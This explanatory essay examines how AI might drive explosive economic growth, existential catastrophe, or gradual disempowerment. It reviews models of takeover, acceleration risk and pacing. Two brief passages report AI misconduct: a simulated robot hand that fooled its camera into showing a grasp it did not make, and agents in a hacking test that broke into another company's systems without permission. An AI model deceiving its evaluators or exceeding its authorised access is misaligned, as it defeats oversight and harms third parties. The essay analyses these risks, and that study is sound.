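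Safe automation is easier to imagine. In this scenario, companies hand nearly all work to AI, the systems do what their owners want, and early accidents lead to better safeguards before anything terrible happens. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, once developers can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, the other four probabilities multiply to about 10%. That leaves about a 90% chance that his chain of events doesn't happen by 2070. Whether growth in those worlds reaches 30% a year depends on bottlenecks.

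An AI-assisted pandemic could happen with aligned AI and an ordinary economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skill and equipment to create a pandemic disease, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 1% a year. If AI gave the same ability to a million people, the chance would rise to 63%. World output could keep growing by 3% a year until the attack. The AI might not be AGI, since a system limited to biology could be enough. The hardest condition to meet is permanent harm, because most attempts would probably fail, and the survivors of even a terrible pandemic might rebuild.

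### Gradual disempowerment

In the last case, the pursuit of growth itself causes the catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of the world without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the authors think it matters more that both have always depended on people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and most income goes to workers.

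AI could remove this need one decision at a time. Suppose a company lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, while its competitor waits for a manager to approve each choice. If the AI decides faster and better, the competitor has to copy the company or go out of business. Managers might all prefer that people make these decisions, yet each would have a good reason to hand them to AI. As companies need fewer workers, people earn a smaller share of the economy's income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

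Governments would face similar incentives. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given them a reason to educate people and listen to them. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI companies would depend much less on its citizens. Voters could still demand laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that gained from automation could spend their growing profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. As people lost economic power, they would therefore also lose some of the political power they would need to regain it.

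People might not notice the danger, because they could be getting richer. Ten years of 30% annual growth would make output nearly fourteen times as large, so people would be almost 40% richer even if their share of income fell from 100% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer decide what most of the economy is for. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities.

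This case is an exception to the division of premises because, like the growth argument, it requires businesses to use AI throughout the economy. Disempowerment would happen fastest if nothing held automation back. If some essential work still required people, growth would be slower, but those people would have bargaining power. Evidence that companies are adopting AI slowly is therefore a reason to expect both slower growth and slower disempowerment. The individual AI systems do not have to be misaligned, since each could do exactly what its owner asked.

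Giving everyone shares in AI companies or a basic income is an obvious remedy and could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people might receive the money while having less and less say over the economy that produced it. The claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of influence would be permanent is more open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Workers who were losing their jobs and influence could interrupt it by striking, rebelling or electing governments that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why each step would be tempting, but the result would be permanent only if people also failed to reverse course while governments still needed them.

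### Why the conclusions still tend to go together

The cases show that either conclusion can be true without the other. The two can still be correlated, because very capable AI makes both more likely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers will build very capable AI this century. If they do, there is a 40% chance of explosive growth and a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, and neither affects the other. If they don't, neither happens. The overall chances are then 20% for explosive growth and 10% for catastrophe. The chance of both is 4%, compared with 2% if the two were uncorrelated. Someone who learned that growth had exploded would have to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, because explosive growth happens only if developers build very capable AI.

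In reality the connection could be closer than in this example. An AI that can run a laboratory to find new medicines might also be able to run one to make weapons. An economy full of automated factories and vehicles would give a hostile AI more to take over. But some connections work in the opposite direction. An early takeover or pandemic could prevent an economic boom, and a frightening accident might lead governments to ban the systems that would have caused the boom.

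Some objections weaken both the growth argument and the catastrophe argument, while others mainly weaken one. If AI never became very capable, neither explosive growth nor a takeover would be likely. Proof that childcare and construction will hold back output for a century would weaken forecasts of explosive growth but do little to rule out a pandemic or an early takeover. Proof that AI systems will always obey their owners would defeat Carlsmith's argument for takeover risk but leave growth, misuse and gradual disempowerment as likely as before.

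### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI could change the world as much as industrialisation did, but he doubted the best-known arguments that it would cause a catastrophe. He explained why in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He used "classic" to mean the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and in essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

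The catastrophe arguments begin with the sudden takeoff that Hanson doubts, in which an AI about as intelligent as a person soon becomes far more intelligent. Its developers have given it a goal that seems harmless but is slightly wrong. In a deliberately silly example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off.

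Garfinkel first objects that this story assumes a sudden jump, from AI that does little that matters to something like a human brain in a box. He expects abilities to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that by the time an AI can do everything a person can, other systems will have been changing the world for years. People would then see small failures before large ones, and could learn from them and use earlier systems to check later ones. Garfinkel admits that warning isn't enough by itself, as the slow response to climate change shows.

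Garfinkel also questions some writers' argument that the AI people build will probably be harmful because most possible goals would lead a very capable AI to do harm. He replies that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, because there is only one way for all the windows to be closed. Engineers still build aeroplanes with closed windows, because they don't choose designs at random. Developers have also trained computers to recognise faces, although nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. They might be able to train AI to respect human preferences the same way.

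Some defenders of the classic arguments compare AI with human evolution. Fairly few genetic changes separate humans from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, yet only humans have gone to the moon. These defenders argue that a small technical advance in AI might have a similarly large effect. Garfinkel takes the comparison seriously but wants someone to work out whether AI development resembles evolution in this way. Others argue that a clever AI would hide its intentions, so people would get no warning. Garfinkel answers that less competent systems would try to deceive people first and get caught. A robot hand trained in simulation had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

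According to *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*, several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises do not appear in *Superintelligence*. But his complaint is partly about what the book leaves out. He couldn't remember anything in it that directly compared a sudden jump with gradual progress.

Carlsmith's version avoids much of this criticism because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump or on one AI taking over the world alone. He also partly agrees with Garfinkel about training, since he thinks selecting against visible power-seeking might help a lot. His argument is most open to attack on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals would all lead AI systems to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Carlsmith's kind of argument needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes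 one. Even if power is useful for many goals, the systems companies build may not pursue it until humanity has none. If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's 5% estimate is hard to justify. The risks from misuse and gradual disempowerment would remain, because neither requires power-seeking AI.

Garfinkel takes the growth argument seriously but doubts the classic arguments for catastrophe. He told Lempel that there was at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but a less than 10% chance of the kind of sudden jump that the classic arguments describe. He called both figures rough. He still supported work on AI safety, which he considered among the best ways to help future generations.

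Both Garfinkel and Carlsmith expect smaller failures to come before any very large one, and some have now happened. METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. This is limited evidence for the catastrophe argument's premise that AI agents may take harmful actions nobody authorised. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking lasting power over people. How companies and governments respond will also be evidence of whether they can correct such failures. None of this helps answer whether AI can take over most of the world's work, or whether construction and childcare would hold back growth if it did.

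## Whether faster progress raises or lowers existential risk

The speed of progress could change the chance of an existential catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that slowing down is often riskier than speeding up, even though many new technologies are dangerous. The world already contains dangerous technologies, and faster progress could shorten the time people spend living with them.

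Aschenbrenner (2019) drafted the first model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner (2020) kept its main conclusion, that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced the model with a new one in a paper of the same title, which they revised again in December 2025.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguishes state risk from transition risk in *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates with each year spent at a given level of technology. As long as countries keep nuclear weapons, for instance, every year brings some chance of a nuclear war. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. An experiment that might release a new disease carries the same risk whether scientists run it this year or in fifty years.

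The hazard rate is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. Adding up the hazard over all years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). If the hazard is 0.1% a year for 200 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%.

Suppose those 200 years are the time it would take, at today's speed, to invent technologies that make the world safe. If all the risk is state risk, doubling the speed halves the time spent in danger:

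| Speed of progress | Years in danger | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 400 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Today's | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Twice today's | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Ten times today's | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |

Even if some levels of technology are more dangerous than others, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each one, so it halves the total hazard. This holds in the model even though people living through the acceleration might think it was a mistake, because they would reach the most dangerous levels sooner and see the hazard rise.

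It is also possible that no level of technology will ever be safe enough. In that case, catastrophe is certain eventually, so temporarily speeding up progress can't make it more likely.

Stopping at today's technology would eventually lead to an existential catastrophe, because the annual risk would never fall. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 700 years and a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The annual risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

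### When speed adds danger

Transition risk, by contrast, does not depend on how fast progress happens. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, whether scientists spread them over a century or finish them in a year. Charles Jones assumes this kind of risk in his models of how much risk to accept for the sake of growth.

Speed could also make each experiment more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn from one before starting the next. But it could make experiments safer if one precaution covers several of them. For example, monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases protects against outbreaks from all of its laboratories.

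Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe these possibilities with an exponent, ζ (zeta). When society moves at speed v, the transition hazard in each year is proportional to v^ζ. The transition takes a number of years proportional to 1/v, so its total risk is proportional to v^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

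To find where acceleration stops helping, take the earlier state risk of 0.2 and add a transition risk of 0.05 at today's speed, with ζ equal to 2. If s is the speed relative to today's,

X = 0.2/s + 0.05 × s

| Speed (s) | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.4 | 0.025 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 41% |

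The safest speed is twice today's, where the two kinds of risk are equal. If the transition risk at today's speed were 0.8 instead of 0.05, the safest speed would be half today's.

The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), as stated in the December revision, is that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes a passage in which they accept that the safest rate can be finite, in which case going faster would increase the risk. This claim is more cautious than saying that faster is always safer, and the world could already be moving faster than the safest rate.

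### Why richer societies might be safer

Everything so far assumes that danger eventually falls as technology advances. Aschenbrenner's second mechanism gives a reason to expect this, based on what people do with their wealth.

Losing $1,000 matters much more to someone who earns $10,000 a year than to someone who earns $100,000, but either would lose everything by dying. So as people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why pollution often rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner suggested that existential risk could follow the same path. Humanity might now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

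In his 2019 draft, the economy produces consumption goods and safety goods:

hazard = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

ε measures how strongly total consumption (C) raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly total safety spending (H) lowers it. If β is larger than ε, doubling both consumption and safety spending makes the world safer. If ε is 1.5 and β is 1, doubling both raises the hazard by 41%, so society has to devote a growing share of its resources to safety. If ε is much larger than β and research runs into sharply diminishing returns, a catastrophe eventually happens no matter how much effort goes into safety.

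The 2024 model has technology raise the hazard directly:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection systems or banning risky production methods. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

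A planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare, giving less weight to welfare further in the future (2% less each year in the example). At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises by 2% a year along with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. Technology keeps growing by 2% a year, but in the long run consumption grows by only 0.8% a year and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year.

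Faster progress also helps because people who expect to be richer have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends more on safety even before the wealth arrives. This is true even of a planner who cares little about the distant future.

Survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling income adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's, the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. If each doubling adds less than the one before, which fits most economists' estimates, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

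The example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2050. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On the billion-year plateau used earlier, arriving ten years sooner was worth 10 units, but a 0.7-point increase in the chance of survival is worth 7 million. If the model is right, faster progress could matter a great deal in the long run because of its effect on safety.

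A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that humanity may still be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If today's risk is low and the peak is very high, it might be better not to climb. But for someone who cares about the next billion years, a 65% chance of reaching safety is worth more than permanent stagnation unless stagnation carries a risk below roughly one in a billion a year. That comparison is not an argument against waiting a few decades and then climbing by a safer route.

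### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the dangers people worry about most. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objects that the model attributes the risk to consumption, when technology is a more plausible source.

The difference matters because a rich society could respond to a danger from burning fuel by burning less. If the danger comes from knowing how to make a deadly virus, consuming less does not remove that knowledge, which people can't easily unlearn, and the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

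Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the newer model withstands this criticism. The model does answer the objection as Thorstad stated it, since technology now raises the hazard however much people consume. But the reply relies on β being larger than α. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, a society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would still see its hazard rise by 41%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. They assume the larger β because survival would otherwise be impossible at any rate of progress, which is not evidence that safety measures are that effective. Thorstad's doubt therefore still applies to whether spending on safety can reduce risk faster than technology increases it.

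### How well the model fits AGI

Much of the danger from AGI is transition risk. Carlsmith's argument, for example, is about what happens when developers first release systems able to seek power. AGI also carries state risk, because the longer people use an AI system, the more chances it has to cause a disaster. Waiting to build AGI also leaves people exposed to nuclear war and pandemics.

Delaying AGI could raise or lower total risk, depending on how much safer developers make it in the meantime. Suppose that introducing AGI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and that all other dangers add 0.1% a year. Waiting a year then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If developers use the year to cut the risk from AGI to 9%, the delay is worthwhile. If they learn nothing and introduce the same system a year later, the delay only adds risk. With these numbers, a year of safety work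 needs to remove only about one hundredth of the risk from AGI to justify the delay.

Safety work might not speed up as much as other progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply when every technology accelerates at once, including protective ones such as vaccines. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Cumulative risk then goes from finite to infinite, so a catastrophe that could have been avoided becomes certain. Speeding up AI alone could have this effect if safety researchers still needed the same number of years to do their work. If AI also sped up safety research, the result would be closer to the case in which every technology accelerates.

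*AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper to support the view that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". That view goes well beyond the paper's conclusions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and in their model much of the benefit of growth comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

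The model's timescale also fits AGI poorly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asks why the graphs span hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. If AGI arrives within a decade or two, the most dangerous transition could be over before societies become rich enough to spend much more on safety. Societies that expect to become richer could still be more careful now, but only if governments plan as far ahead as the model's planner does.

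Unlike the planner, governments also compete with each other. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, notes that countries might build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite his later work with Elliott Thornley, which argues that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. For AGI, competition is a more serious problem than the public's unwillingness to pay, because careful developers risk falling behind.

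The model also doesn't cover every existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft excludes permanent authoritarian rule and focuses on disasters that would kill most people or make life almost worthless. Wealth might do little to prevent a harmful value lock-in, since the group with the power to impose one could also decide how to spend the money.

### The order of inventions

Bostrom argues that people should try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, an idea he calls differential technological development. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they arrive overall.

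Suppose that in 20 years people will be able to engineer a deadly virus and that in 30 years they will have a vaccine against it. In between, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year.

| Change | Virus possible | Vaccine ready | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 9.5% |
| All progress half as fast | Year 40 | Year 60 | 18% |
| All progress twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
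| Vaccine ten years earlier | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0% |
| Virus ten years later | Year 30 | Year 30 | 0% |

Doubling the speed of all progress halves the danger, as in the state-risk model, but closing the gap between a dangerous technology and the defence against it removes the danger. So slowing one technology can reduce risk even when slowing all of them would increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may well do more good than changing the speed of all research.

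*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, directing some effort to goals other than faster science could be quite valuable, even if only for several years. Society would not have to slow science down to do this.

It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies will be protective, and the same research can lead to both protective and dangerous ones. A method that helps developers understand an AI system might also help them build a more powerful one. People also can't fully choose whether protective or dangerous technologies come first, because researchers may be unable to find the flaws in a new kind of AI until somebody has built an early version.

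### Proposals to pace frontier AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The tools would make one possible if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

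Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark among the signatories. They fear that companies under intense competitive pressure will use AI to automate AI research and that progress will speed up sharply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to slowing down in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to be the only one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after its agents broke into Hugging Face that companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden".

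The signatories' request is closer to differential technological development than to a general slowdown, since medicine and energy research could continue while AI companies caught up on safety. But if the growth argument is correct and AGI would speed up all of science, delaying AGI would also delay protection against other dangers.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what pacing AI development could achieve. Its "step hazard" is transition risk, the danger of training a stronger model, and depends on how far AI advances, not on how fast. Slowing down alone therefore leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of exposure to state risk. A slower pace helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make later models safer.

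He considers several rules, including four from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier AI, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (70%, for example) and for published safety research (25%);
- a requirement that companies use only models at least nine months old for their AI research;
- a limit on each company's existential risk, such as 1% a month, which outside assessors would enforce.

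If all computing power went to customers during a pause, people would spend more months exposed to current models without gaining any new safety knowledge. Gan also considers a pause in which companies move their research computing power to safety work.

His scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Because of foreign rivals, companies can delay by at most 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times a limit set close to 1% a month. To meet that limit, researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, which would take about 17 months using all the available computing power.

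That seems to fit within the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the scenario, no rule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline, even if companies spent the whole period on safety.

One strategy is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the usual pace. Computing power in the scenario quadruples each year, so a company that waited a year could do its planned research with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. At the lowest productivity that keeps this strategy within both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

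Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and his model does not include rivals' reactions. Amodei has argued that today's AI models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

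## How much risk faster growth could justify

If AGI could either enrich everyone or kill everyone, people need a way to decide how much risk of extinction the wealth would justify. Charles Jones, the economist who described bottlenecks as "weak links", treats this as an ordinary trade-off. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) finds that society could rationally accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none, depending mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Before *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in December 2024, Jones changed the second of its two models, which greatly affected its most surprising result.

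### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a chance δ of human extinction. Without the AI there is no growth. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI and immediately finds out whether it has survived. If it has, people consume the same amount every year from then on.

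Let c₀ be what each person consumes today, and let u(c) be the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c. Society then wants to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of survival and the second is the survivors' welfare. Running the AI for longer raises the second and lowers the first. At the best stopping point the gain and the loss are equal:

g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c)

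Here u′(c) is the welfare that one more unit of consumption would add. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v(c) = g ÷ δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore use the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption.

To apply the rule, Jones starts from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is now roughly 6. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. One year of use then adds $4,000 to each person's consumption in every later year. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of $250,000, or $2,500 for each of those years, and the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the loss is $5,000 and society should never switch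 the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year (10% ÷ 6). Population size and the weight people give to the future don't affect this comparison, because both change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

### How quickly wealth loses its value

People value safety more as they get richer, so v rises while the AI runs. If the risk is 1%, society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

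With today's consumption set to 1, growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the results are as follows.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Years of use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − ½ | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times richer, which is about the gap in living standards between the United States and the poorest countries today. In the second row, people stop after four and a half years, because by then a year of life is already worth ten years of consumption.

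At a risk of 2% a year, the best choice in all three rows is not to use the AI at all. So with logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best period of use from 40 years to zero. Jones describes his two values for the risk as "completely made up", and the experts he has in mind disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for deciding whether or how long to use the AI.

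It also shows why people who accept the same forecasts might still disagree. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their consumption, and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Jones's planner makes one choice for everyone, based on the average American, but most people are much poorer than that, and extinction would kill even those who had refused the risk.

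### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

The second model simplifies the choice to adopting AI permanently or never adopting it. Adoption brings a single, immediate chance of extinction, then faster growth and perhaps longer lives if humanity survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

When γ is 2, the welfare of the whole future, counted in years of today's consumption for each person now alive, is

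7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone could consume without limit, and the second is the value lost because consumption is limited. The rate r equals the discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. A high r means the distant future gets little weight, either because the planner discounts it or because few people will be alive then. In Jones's main example, r is 2%. Society should adopt AI if the chance of survival multiplied by welfare with AI is greater than welfare without it.

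| Future | Total welfare | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, and half as many deaths each year | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption, and half as many deaths each year | 467 | 30% |

Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds only about two percentage points to the acceptable risk, because utility is bounded (it has a ceiling) whenever γ is above 1. On the scale used here, a year of life scores 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption, so unlimited wealth would make life only one sixth better. If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, they should accept a risk of at most one in seven (14%) to reach 7. But ordinary growth would raise their score towards 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the acceptable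 risk is 2.6%.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists usually prefer values of γ above 1.

Longer lives are different because an extra year of life scores between 6 and 7, however rich people are. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both determine how many years people live. For a society as rich as the United States, the prospect of medical progress therefore justifies much more risk than the prospect of higher consumption, which justifies very little on its own.

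Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, reports Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. Somebody with unlimited money today can buy medicines and devices that nobody could have bought a thousand years ago. The point resembles Trammell's example of the string quartets. If AI gave everyone infinite consumption and its inventions doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, and nothing else could raise it, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula would rise from 7.1% to 54%. Economists estimate γ from choices among goods that already exist, which gives little evidence of how good life could become with goods that nobody has invented.

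### What happens when the future counts fully

Counting future welfare in full, as longtermists do, brings r closer to zero. If AI gives people infinite consumption but does not lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk is

1/7 × r ÷ (r + 2%)

This is 7.1% when r is 2%, 3.1% when r is 0.55%, and zero when r is zero. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling within a few centuries, so infinite consumption would improve only those centuries, whereas extinction would destroy every century after them. "Astronomical Waste" uses the same reasoning.

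If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. In Jones's example, r falls to 0.55% without AI but to 0.05% with it, and the acceptable risk of extinction rises to 91%. It is strange that caring more about future generations should make a planner willing to accept such a high risk of extinction.

This happens because the model sets each year's births as a fixed share of the people alive, so when fewer people die, more are alive to have children. If the planner doesn't discount the future at all, the numbers in the example describe a population that shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% a year with it. Over all future years, that adds up to about 182 years of human life for each person now alive without AI, and 2,000 with it. A planner who wants as many good years of life as possible will therefore accept a 91% risk in exchange for eleven times as many.

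Jones tests whether the assumption about births matters with an example in which the same number of people are born each year regardless of how many are alive. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of life-years, and the acceptable risk is 50%. He concludes that the assumption is not important, since 50% is still an enormous risk. But 50% is much lower than the earlier figure, and other assumptions lower it further.

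| Assumption | What doubling life expectancy adds | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Births are a fixed share of the population | Eleven times as many years of life | 91% |
| The same number of people are born each year | Twice as many years of life | 50% |
| The same, but people discount their own future by 1% a year | One third more value in each life | 25% |
| The total population is fixed | No extra years of life | Close to 0% |

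The third row matches Houlden's summary of the later version of the model, in which Jones separates the rate at which society discounts future generations from the rate at which people discount their own later years. In this version, even a planner who treats all generations equally accepts only about a 25% risk, because each person cares less about their second century of life than about their first.

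The last row is a simple extension. If the Earth could support only a certain number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and a planner who counted total years of life would see no benefit in longer lives. People alive today might still strongly want to live to 200. The willingness to risk everything for longer lives therefore depends on whether those lives add to the population or replace others.

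### Waiting and making AI safer

Jones's planner can't wait for a safer AI or pay to make one. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety research is still reducing the risk, and says his calculations apply once it no longer can. He also notes that the planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, and if they are right, all of the limits would be lower. The models cover only extinction, not other existential catastrophes.

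Houlden adds two of the missing possibilities to the first model. One is that the economy keeps growing by 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% risk, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15, because switching the AI off no longer means giving up all growth. In another case, the 2% growth makes AI not worth using at all. The effect is smaller if AI brings growth of 30% a year, since 2% then replaces much less of what is lost by switching it off.

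The other possibility is a six-month pause. Houlden supposes that AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, and that pausing would cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra wealth loses its value slowly and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause makes the future 3.27% more valuable, and at worst about 0.4% less valuable. A planner with a γ of 2 gains little because, by Jones's rule, they would run such an AI for only about five years, so making it slightly safer doesn't reduce their total risk much.

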